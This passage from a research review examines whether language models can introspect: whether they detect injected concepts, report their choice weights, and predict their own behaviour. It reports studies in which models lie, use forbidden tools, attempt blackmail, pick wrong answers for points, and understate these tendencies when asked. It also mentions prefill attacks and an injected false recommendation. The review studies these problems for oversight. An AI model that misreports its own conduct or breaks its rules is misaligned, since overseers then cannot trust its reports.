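Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed some. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer where the model was best at noticing injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way through, had no effect. Lindsey infers that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. He suggests that some attention heads may compare the word in the reply with the word the model had predicted. Such a check would be useful in deployment, because people often prefill replies to get models to break their rules.

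The experiment is good evidence that the model uses its earlier activations when it judges whether it meant to say something. In the terms of section 1, its answer depends on an internal state and the influence is internal. But the answer is false, because Lindsey, not the model, wrote the word. The injection arguably gave the model a real inclination to say "bread", which it reported correctly, but that inclination did not produce the word. The check apparently compares the word with what came before, without establishing how the word got there.

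It may not even detect an intention. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features for a planned word seem to represent only the word, not the fact that it is planned. Lindsey extracted his patterns when the model was about to talk about the concept, which makes it more plausible that they resemble an intention. But the model might still accept "bread" merely because the idea of bread was already active. An experiment could separate these possibilities by activating the idea in a way that gives the model no reason to say the word, then checking whether the model still claims to have meant it.

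The model also made up reasons for the false intention. In one example, it confidently gave a plausible explanation of why the word came to mind. In the "bread" example, its explanation was so odd that the model noticed and backed away from it. These explanations are confabulations in the sense of section 1, because the actual reason was the injection. Someone who heard only the plausible explanation could not tell that the word was not the model's own, and apparently the model could not tell either.

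For an agent that learns about itself from its record, this is a more serious problem than an ordinary memory gap. Suppose someone slips a recommendation for the 9.15 to Lyon into one of the travel assistant's past replies. If the assistant had been thinking about trains at the time, it might accept the recommendation as its own and give a reason for making it. Lindsey didn't test a case like this, since he used single words and injected the matching concept himself, but it follows from the kind of check his results suggest.

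### Models that rate their own impulsiveness

Researchers can also ask a model to rate its planning with a number. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested whether such ratings match what happens inside the model. The study used eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After every turn, the researchers asked it to rate how impulsive it was feeling from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer so that they wouldn't affect later turns. They asked about happiness, interest and focus in the same way.

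They averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of using the digit it would have written. For example, if the model gave 3 a probability of 0.5, 4 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.2, its rating would be 3.7. This average picks up differences that the written digit, 3, would miss.

To get an internal measure, they had each model answer the same neutral questions under two instructions, one to emphasise foresight and contingency steps and the other to favour snap judgements. The difference between the average activations under the two instructions gave a direction from planning to impulsiveness. They then measured how far along this direction the model's activations were during each reply, before asking for a rating.

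The rating had almost no relation to this measure. When a reply was one standard deviation more impulsive than usual, the rating was only 0.03 standard deviations higher on average, which is not distinguishable from zero. At the start of the model's answer to the rating question, the figure was 0.09, which is statistically significant but small and comes mostly from three of the eight models. The relation was stronger for happiness ratings, at 0.11 before the question and 0.33 after it.

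Asking the question also changed what Martorell and Bianchi were trying to measure. The internal score was about three standard deviations further towards "impulsive" when they asked it than at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. The shift was nearly as large when they asked how long the last reply had been, so the word "impulsive" did not cause it. A model asked for a number is in a different state from one giving travel advice, and its rating seems to reflect its state while answering.

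Steering the models along the direction supports this. Moving from the planning end to the impulsive end raised the impulsiveness rating by 0.97 points on average. The rating rose by between 0.7 and 3.0 points in seven models but fell by 4.6 in the smallest Gemma. In Llama 3.2 3B, the direction had more effect than any of 20 random directions of the same size, but in the 1B version its effect did not stand out from theirs. When Martorell and Bianchi varied the timing in the 3B model, steering during the conversation barely changed the rating, while steering from the question onwards produced most of the effect.

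Some self-reports may work differently. Martorell and Bianchi cite Kumaran and colleagues, who found that when a model states its confidence in an answer, it draws on a representation it formed and stored while writing that answer. A model could in principle do the same with a plan. The impulsiveness ratings show little sign of this. Even when Martorell and Bianchi asked how impulsive the model had felt while writing its last reply, the figure rose only from 0.03 to 0.07.

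More basically, these ratings are weak evidence of whether models know that they plan, because the internal direction comes from instructions about how to behave and seems to measure how cautious or hasty the replies are. One of the texts that Martorell and Bianchi used to check the impulsive end was "Pick the option that feels right and jump in." A model could plan the ending of that sentence as it writes, and it could produce a ten-point contingency plan out of habit. Even if the ratings had followed the direction perfectly, they would have shown only that the models can report their own tone. In two of the models, the direction may not measure tone well either, since stronger steering did not make the replies sound more impulsive to an outside judge.

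### What it would take to know that one plans

A model's claim that it plans ahead may only repeat its training text, and it is too general to be simply true or false. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models they studied use separate planning mechanisms for separate tasks. Qwen3 14B chooses articles to fit an upcoming noun but seldom writes a line of verse to fit an upcoming rhyme. An accurate self-model would have to distinguish between these tasks, and ideally between cases where the upcoming noun led the model to write "a" and cases where it wrote "a" by default.

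Researchers could test this with existing tools. They could use interventions to find the tasks on which a model prepares for a later word, then ask the model to identify them. Another model given the same texts would provide the outside-observer control. To check that the answers depend on the planning, researchers could suppress the features for the planned word and see whether the model stops claiming to have had one in mind. Martorell and Bianchi's results suggest that researchers would need to record the plan before asking about it, because asking a model which rhyme it has chosen might make it choose one.

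For the travel company's assistant, the plan would be a booking, which no single word represents. For such cases, Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a direction that stands for a whole action, such as making a certain suggestion, and tracing back what caused it. The company would have evidence of a plan if the trace from "suggest the hotel beside the station" led to a representation of a later train booking, and if suppressing that representation changed the choice of hotel. It could then ask the assistant why it picked that hotel and compare the answer with the trace.

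## Models that report how they weigh a choice

A model that cannot describe its plans might still be able to report accurately how it weighs one thing against another. For example, the travel company's assistant may choose a noisier hotel room for a shorter walk to the station. Researchers can measure how much extra noise it will accept by having it choose between many pairs of hotels, then compare the result with the tradeoff it reports.

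In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters and assigned each character a single kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. An option's score was the sum of its attribute values, each multiplied by the character's weight for that attribute, and the character chose the option with the higher score.

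The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings, so general knowledge about buyers would not help. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

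To get the self-reports, the researchers showed the model a pair of options and told it to state how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without giving its choice. They averaged ten such reports for each character. They collected every choice and every report in a separate conversation, so the model could not look back at its choices and infer the weights from them.

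### Recovering weights from choices

Here is a smaller example, with invented numbers. An assistant chooses hotels for Captain Nemo, and the hotels differ only in room size, noise and distance from the station. For each attribute, *d* is the difference between hotel A and hotel B, divided by the attribute's full range. If rooms range from 10 to 50 square metres and A's room is 20 square metres larger, *d* is 0.5. The assistant sees many pairs of each of these kinds:

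| Hotel A compared with hotel B | *d* for size | *d* for noise | *d* for distance | How often it picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and noisier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 73% |
| Larger and nearer the station | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 82% |
| Noisier and nearer the station | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 18% |

Logistic regression assumes that the weights determine the probability *P* of picking A:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

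The left side is about 1 for the first row, 1.5 for the second and −1.5 for the third. That gives three equations with three unknowns:

- 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1
- 0.5w₁ − 0.5w₃ = 1.5
- 0.5w₂ − 0.5w₃ = −1.5

The solution is w₁ = 4, w₂ = −2 and w₃ = 1. The assistant likes large rooms, dislikes noise about half as strongly, and slightly prefers to be far from the station. In the real experiment, the options differed in all five attributes and the model answered each pair once, so the regression found the weights that best fitted all the answers.

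Suppose the assistant now reports weights of 60 for size, 20 for noise and −20 for distance. The correlation between actual weights *w* and stated weights *s* is

r = Σ(w − w̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(w − w̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where w̄ and s̄ are the averages, here 1 and 20. The top comes to 120 and the bottom to √(18 × 3,200), or 240, so r is 0.5. The assistant is right about the attribute that matters most to it and has the other two the wrong way round. Its use of larger numbers makes no difference, because a correlation ignores scale.

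### How accurate the reports were

Across all 500 attributes, the stated weights correlated with the weights the models used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which had not been fine-tuned on the characters' choices. Their answers correlated with the weights the fine-tuned models used at only 0.10 and −0.01.

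The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, before swapping the halves and averaging the results. In a further experiment, they trained the models on reports for all 100 characters and tested them on 100 new ones, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Nobody had planted any weights for these, so the models chose by whatever they already believed about such a person. These are the correlations between stated and actual weights:

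| Weights | Model | Before report training | After report training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Planted | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Already in the model | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Already in the model | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues give about 0.80 as the highest correlation anyone has found in people.

Newer models also give partly accurate accounts without special training. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had GPT-5-mini and three other models choose between drugs, policies or software tools with four attributes each, then name the attribute that had mattered most. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80 per cent of new ones. The models named the attribute with the most influence in the regression 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from random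 guessing.

In all these studies, the researchers listed the attributes for the model. Models may fail to report other influences. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared models' hotel choices with the reasons they gave. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1 per cent of the measured influence on choices, but the models mentioned it in at most 0.7 per cent of their reasons. One model cited the hotel's brand in 55 per cent of its reasons, although brand had almost no effect. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made much the same mistake when they favoured the right-most stockings but attributed their choice to something else.

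### Silent simulation

Even when choices and reports are kept in separate conversations, a model could still work out choices silently while it writes its report. Simulating a single choice would reveal only which option wins, which isn't enough to determine the weights. But the model could compute how strongly it would prefer a larger room if everything else were equal, report that as the weight for size, and then do the same for noise.

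Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, provide some evidence against the idea that models produce these reports by simulating choices and reading the weights off them. They repeated the experiment on open models and tracked choices and reports during training. After 1,000 steps, Qwen3-32B's choices already followed the planted weights at a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. If the model had been reading its reports off simulated choices, the reports should have been fairly good as soon as the choices were. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report the planted weights.

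The model might have begun to simulate its choices between those two points. When Atkinson and colleagues let it reason in writing before answering, its reports were comparatively accurate throughout training, perhaps because it could try out choices as it wrote. The delay was also absent in Google's Gemma 4, where either the two abilities improved together or reporting stayed poor.

A report based on simulation would still depend on the weights, because they would produce the simulated choices. It would therefore count as introspection by the definition in section 1, but it would give the model little advantage over an outsider. Singh and colleagues point out that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate its weights, as the researchers did. Atkinson and colleagues used 16 one-letter choices per character for their estimate and averaged the self-report over 24 longer answers.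 Song and colleagues' standard compares the reliability of a self-report with that of outside methods that use no more computation. The model probably has no privileged access to its weights by this standard. It has an advantage only over someone who cannot question it about its choices.

### Better guessing or better access

For the planted weights, training on correct reports is unlikely to have only taught the models to guess better. Macbeth's weights can't be used to predict Thor's, so a model trained on reports about Macbeth can improve on Thor only by using something it had already learned about Thor. It may simply have learned to express that knowledge better. For example, a model without this training might tone down a strange preference for low ceilings because most people like high ones, and training on correct reports could teach it that strange answers can be right.

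Common sense may help a model report the weights it already had, as opposed to the planted ones. Most people could guess that Jean Valjean would want a cheap and filling cereal, and the model presumably chooses on the same basis. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their models gave better-than-chance reports before learning any planted weights, and they suspect that common sense guides both the choices and the reports. The rise from 0.46 to 0.71 could therefore come partly from the model applying common sense more carefully.

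A useful control would be to train a different model on the same correct reports and ask it about GPT-4o's weights. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a more general task. The researchers fine-tuned an "observer" onto an existing assistant to report on the assistant's behaviour, and the observer did better than outside models trained on the same data. They caution that the observer may still only be predicting the assistant's behaviour, as any outside model would, and that its advantage does not show that it can describe internal states that leave no trace in the output.

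### A correct report with the wrong cause

Morris and Plunkett, two of the researchers behind the original experiment, later published an objection that applies to it. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025) points out that fine-tuning can affect a model's report by two routes. It can change how the model chooses, and the report can then depend on that change. Or it can change the choices and the report separately, which they call causal bypassing. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model risk-seeking and also stores the fact "I am risk-seeking". If the model then stopped taking risks, it would still report taking them.

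In the same way, training a model on 50 choices by Macbeth might teach it to reject high ceilings and, separately, teach it the fact that Macbeth dislikes them. The model could use that fact to give an accurate report even if it never used it to choose. Random weights and separate conversations rule out guessing and rereading, but they don't rule out this possibility. Plunkett and colleagues had already acknowledged that their training might have taught the model to report the weights without looking inward.

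The route that produces the report matters because stored facts cover only the situations that training covered. The travel company would most want a report when something new has changed the assistant's choices, which is when a stored description would be out of date. Morris and Plunkett propose changing the internal state in a way that the model could not plausibly report correctly except by observing that state. They cited Lindsey's detection of injected concepts as the only experiment they knew of that met this standard, but added in a note that it might not meet it either.

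In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on accurate reports leads to bypassing. They trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of a single neuron at a given word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers overwrote the activation with a different value, most of the models' reports did not change to match, which means the models had been estimating the activation from other information correlated with it. Overwriting values during training as well, and rewarding the models for reporting the new ones, largely fixed the problem and also improved reports on unfamiliar kinds of text.

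A model can estimate a neuron's activation from the text, but it can't infer Thor's random weights from a description of two refrigerators. Tang and colleagues' result therefore gives more reason to doubt the improvement on the 100 new characters, whose weights a model could guess using common sense, than to doubt the reports of Thor's weights. Nobody has yet trained a model on choice weights in this way, partly because it is hard to change one weight inside a network without changing anything else.

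Atkinson and colleagues looked instead for a shared cause of the choices and the reports. They added each character's preferences to the model as a small separate component called an adapter, and estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 across 32 adapters that produced accurate reports, compared with 0.08 across 32 that produced equally good choices but poor reports. In the accurate group, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of 64, while in the other group choosing relied most on layer 49. The location of the layers also seems to matter in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which reported much better when the researchers fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

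This is the best evidence so far that some models' choices and reports draw on the same stored preferences. If they do, changing those preferences would change both. But the two groups overlap, so the measure cannot show whether a particular report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate adapter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

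### From weights to goals

Suppose the travel company's assistant reports a weight of 70 on being near the station, and both its choices and an internal test confirm that weight. The company now knows part of the assistant's strategy, but not the reason for it. The assistant might favor those hotels to get guests to book trains, to spare them a taxi fare, or out of a habit of picking whatever is near a station.

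The weights a model gives to different attributes usually serve some further goal. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the instructions specified that goal, such as choosing the drug that would most improve patients' health over five years. A model that weighted safety heavily could have been pursuing that goal or trying to avoid lawsuits, and an accurate report of the weight would be the same in either case. The weights in Plunkett and colleagues' study are even less direct evidence of the model's own goals, because they belong to characters the model plays. The same model favours one set of attributes as Macbeth and another as Thor, but it follows the prompt in each role.

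Choosing by weights does not require planning either. A model can multiply each feature by its weight, add the results and pick the hotel with the larger total without predicting what will happen to anyone who stays there. This is a habit in the sense of section 1, however precise the weights are, and the model could report it perfectly.

Even the weights are harder to identify outside an experiment. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) note that real options tend to differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference drove a choice. Hotels near stations, for example, are often also noisier and cheaper. The company could separate some of these factors by inventing hotels in which they vary independently. To separate the assistant's possible goals, though, it would have to change what being near the station leads to, as the rail strike in section 1 would.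 The company could ask the assistant in advance which hotels it would pick during a strike, then compare its answer with the hotels it picks.

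## Models that predict their own behaviour

The travel company could ask its assistant to predict its own behaviour, such as which hotels it would pick during a rail strike. An assistant that knows it is aiming at train bookings should be able to say that it would stop favouring hotels near the station that day. It should also predict this better than an outsider who has only its ordinary transcripts, in which the trains are always running. Researchers can check the prediction without looking inside the model, by putting it in that situation and seeing what it does. But an accurate prediction is weaker evidence about goals, because an assistant that adds timetables out of habit could correctly predict that it will add the next one without knowing whether the timetables serve any purpose.

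### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned language models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, a prompt might quote a question and ask for the second character of the answer the model would give. For comparison, they fine-tuned a different model to make the same predictions about the first, using records of the first model's behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the other models predicted them. When Binder and colleagues deliberately changed a model's behaviour after this training, it still predicted itself accurately. This counts against the causal bypassing described in section 6, because a stored description of the old behaviour would have been out of date.

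The models succeeded only on simple tasks. For some properties, typically those of longer answers, they did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. They had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a user's objection would influence their answers. The training also did not clearly improve their results on a separate test of models' knowledge about themselves and their circumstances.

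Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as a possible explanation. Suppose someone asks the assistant, "If you had to name a railway station in Lyon, what would be the second letter of your answer?" The assistant can work out which station it would name, such as "Perrache", and write "e". Another model that leans towards "Part-Dieu" would write "a", so it would be wrong about the assistant even if it knew Lyon equally well. The assistant has to do all of this while computing a single token, because it writes nothing down first. That would explain why predictions about long answers are a problem, since predicting the last word of a story would require the assistant to compose the whole story silently.

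Like the silently simulated choices in section 6, a prediction made this way would count as introspection but give the model little advantage over someone who can just ask it to name a station. The simulation also need not involve any description of the model. Lindsey reads these results as showing that a model predicts itself better because it has access to its own learned abstractions, but not that it is explicitly aware of how it processes anything. He also cites an experiment by Laine and colleagues that is closer to the question of goals. They asked models which of two decision rules they would follow when both applied equally well, much as the coin and the exit both explained a run to the right in section 2. All the models did only marginally better than chance.

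### A model's nearest relative

The control in *Looking Inward* has a weakness. Two models from different companies differ in their training text, size and typical behaviour, so each may predict the other poorly. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and that similarity alone could make it the better predictor of its own behaviour.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this with 21 open models of up to 405 billion parameters. Some of the models differed only in the random seed used to start their training. If a model has privileged access to itself, its reports should match its own behaviour better than they match the behaviour of a model that differs only in its seed.

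They used pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other is not, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

direct preference = ln P(sentence 1) − ln P(sentence 2)

stated preference = ln P("1") − ln P("2")

The direct preference comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences. The stated preference comes from its answer when asked which sentence is better, averaged over both orders of presentation. Suppose a model finds "The keys are on the table" 20 times as probable as "The keys is on the table". Its direct preference is ln 20, or 3.0. If it answers "1" with probability 0.9 and "2" with probability 0.1, its stated preference is ln 9, or 2.2. Across the sentence pairs, Song and colleagues correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of other models.

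Nearly all the models could tell good grammar from bad, both in their reports and in the probabilities they assigned, so they understood the question. Yet on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between reports and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The correlation was higher between models that were more similar. Once the researchers adjusted for that similarity, a model's reports were no more closely related to its own probabilities than to those of other models. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and strings of random words, where there was no right answer for all the models to agree on.

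This makes the result from *Looking Inward* harder to interpret but does not overturn it. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues did not. Geiping's models in section 4 learned to report which next word they had ranked third, so training can give a model some access to its own word predictions. The grammar study shows that the models it tested do not use such access by default. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

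### Four tasks without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find a self-prediction advantage in models without special training. (In the title, π is the symbol for a policy, as in section 2.) Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks:

- The model predicts which word will come at a given position in its answer, without writing the answer first.
- It reads a moral dilemma and predicts how likely it would be to choose each of two options after reasoning step by step.
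- It reads a text that it produced earlier and picks out the prompt that led to it from several paraphrases.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word.

Across ten models, accuracy ranged from 38 to 60 per cent on predicting a word and from 36 to 61 per cent on recognising the prompt. No model did best on every task. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

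The comparison did not adjust for similarity, so the objection from the grammar study applies here too. It is especially strong for the clue-writing task, where every model scored above 90 per cent. A copy of a model shares all its associations. If the clue writer associates "harbour" with "boat", the guesser will too, so the two copies can succeed without any self-knowledge.

The dilemmas are more interesting, because they require the model to forecast the outcome of a long process. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They compared GPT-5.2's choices after reasoning with its forecast of those choices, and with the answer it gave immediately. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities by

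D(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

where *p* holds the probabilities after reasoning and *q* holds the forecast or the immediate answer. Suppose the model chooses option A 80 per cent of the time after reasoning. If it had forecast 70 per cent, the distance is about 0.03. If its immediate answer gave A 40 per cent, the distance is about 0.33. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, and Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour without having to act it out.

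A simpler explanation is that telling a model to predict the result of careful reasoning may make it consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. When the model had to forecast, its attention in one late layer was spread more evenly over the text. Copying that attention pattern into the run where it answered immediately reproduced 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two answers. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. A useful control would be to ask GPT-5.2 what some other AI would decide after careful reasoning, and see whether that answer is just as close to GPT-5.2's own reasoned choices.

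### Predicting what would change an answer

A model's explanation of one answer can also serve as a forecast, because it implies what the model would do in different circumstances. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much such explanations helped a separate model predict the behaviour of the model that gave them. It then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. In every family, the model's own explanations helped more. Some of this advantage may come from models having access to their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which does not produce any. The replacement explanations all came from different families, so the comparison does not show how much a near-twin's explanations would have helped.

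Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions and fine-tuned models on the answers. The models became much better at predicting the effects of edits, even on prompts from a source they had not trained on. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models did this by introspection or privileged access. The models might have learned from the training examples which kinds of edit tend to matter.

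Predicting the effect of an edit differs from the tasks on which models succeeded in *Looking Inward*. To simulate the effect, a model would have to work out two whole replies and compare them, which is much harder than producing one letter. This difficulty may also explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage with hints. Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading the activations of the model it was predicting, but it did no better with any of them than with the transcript alone. Information from inside a model is therefore not enough to predict what the model will do.

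### Predicting tendencies in nine evaluations

The company would mostly want to know about tendencies, such as how often its assistant recommends the train when the coach is cheaper. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own tendencies in nine evaluations. Four cover demographic bias in decisions such as loans, accuracy on exam questions, giving up a correct answer when a user objects, and choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points. Three test lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail in a simulated workplace. The last two use a simulated airline service desk and count how often the model breaks company policy and how often it transfers the customer to a human.

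Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models, six of which were small or medium-sized. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were each tested with and without a reasoning stage, which made twelve entries in total. Before scoring the final test data, the researchers fixed all their settings and wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, of which nine held exactly and one held in part.

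They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each. To test how often the model gave in to objections, they used exam subjects as the conditions and measured the share of correct answers it abandoned. They also asked the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in such situations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions.

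Suppose a model abandons 10 per cent of its correct answers in law, 20 per cent in history, 40 per cent in physics and 50 per cent in chemistry, and that it predicts 5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. The correlation between the predicted and actual rates is 0.90, because the model has put the subjects in nearly the right order, although its predictions are 20 points too low on average. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0 per cent for every subject, which gives no order, and Blandfort and Pawar score this as zero.

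Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain sampling error. With 20 questions per subject, a model that truly gives in 30 per cent of the time may do so on four questions or eight. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the best attainable correlation, called the noise ceiling, by simulating repeated measurements. The ceiling is the square root of the correlation between two simulated sets of measurements, so a correlation of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.9. They excluded cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71 or the model's behaviour hardly varied.

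They also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If *r* is the correlation between its measured rates and the average measured rates of other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling, then

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

On exam accuracy, the share was about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard and the average of the others reaches about 98 per cent of the ceiling. On breaking airline policy, it was about 0.97, so the other models' behaviour barely helped to predict it. Poor self-prediction is therefore more informative on the airline evaluation than on the exam, where there was almost nothing specific to the model to predict. The share is an upper limit, since a model may differ from others in ways it could never report. It also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

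### What the predictions track

These are the average correlations with the target model's behaviour:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same rates | +0.28 |
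| The model, shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact items and asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models, shown the exact items and asked about themselves (average) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | +0.53 |

Predictions improved when the models had more information, but not when the question was about the model itself instead of AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference between the two questions (+0.24 versus +0.28) is small enough to be chance. Models also predicted no better from their own past records than from those of other models. Six of the models each read the records of all six and predicted the rates in conditions that the records left out. Their predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.24 for their own records and 0.25 for the other models' records.

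The +0.35 for other models' answers is slightly unfair to the target model, because an average of many answers is less noisy than one model's answers. A better comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. If the models had used knowledge of themselves, the gap should have been much larger, at least on evaluations where the models behave very differently from one another.

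A model asked about AI agents in general might simulate itself and report the result, in which case the control would also measure self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the questions so that the word "you" appeared only in the test items, and the scores hardly changed. The models may still have simulated themselves, because reading an item may be enough to make a model start working out its own answer. Their development data hint at this. When models predicted how another named model would do on exam questions, their predictions fitted their own results (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). But the self-prediction advantage on the exam had almost disappeared in the final test data.

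The models' answers may still contain a little information about the models themselves. When given the exact items, they added 0.12 to what other models' average behaviour could predict, mostly on demographic bias and giving in to objections. Some of that gain could come from reading the items well, since another model might have made the same prediction. Frontier models showed no clear advantage over smaller ones. Their bare self-reports scored 0.02 higher on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, with an uncertainty range from −0.12 to +0.17. When reasoning improved a model's predictions about itself, it also improved its predictions about AI agents in general.

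### A flattering bias

Models did predict different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves, so they were not just giving low numbers to every question about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is descriptive, but they had predicted in advance that self-reports would be too low.

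Models seem to state a policy when asked what they would do, answering "I would not" and giving a rate of 0. The same models estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. Describing the misbehaviour more explicitly made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer 75 per cent of the time, but it predicted 0 when the question spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

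Such denials might hide knowledge that a model has. When Blandfort and Pawar asked only which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22, perhaps because the model did not have to state an incriminating rate. In another test, the model reported only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, so it could be honest without admitting to any specific one, but this recovered no information. Blandfort and Pawar concede that their tests cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. Either way, if the travel company's assistant says that it would never push a more expensive ticket, the company has learned little about how often the assistant does.

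### Training that changes the behaviour it describes

If models don't know their own tendencies, developers could try to teach them by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using the tendency to favour "yes" regardless of what the model is agreeing to, which varies a lot between models. For example, a model that endorses small lies in 80 per cent of cases where "yes" is the endorsing answer, but in only 50 per cent of cases where "no" is, has a gap of 30 points.

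After the training, all four models were much better at predicting their gaps on new categories of question. For Gemma 4 31B, the correlation rose from 0.76 to about 0.95. But the training also changed the gaps, by 5 points on average for Gemma and 27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama had learned from a record of its behaviour before the training, so its predictions were partly out of date. Developers could measure the new behaviour and train on that, but this would change the behaviour again. The behaviour settles only if each round changes it less than the last, and Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round.

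Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. On demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after the training. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical, so only the remaining 0.09 of the increase for self-reports could be a gain in self-knowledge.

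They also repeated the kind of training used in *Looking Inward*, with 30,000 examples in which a model predicts some property of its next answer. They then tested the same trained models on both single answers and the tendencies in their own evaluations:

| Model | Single answers: correct before → after | Tendencies: correlation before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
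| Qwen3 30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 38 to 43 per cent of the time. The training therefore taught the models to predict single answers but barely changed their knowledge of their own tendencies.

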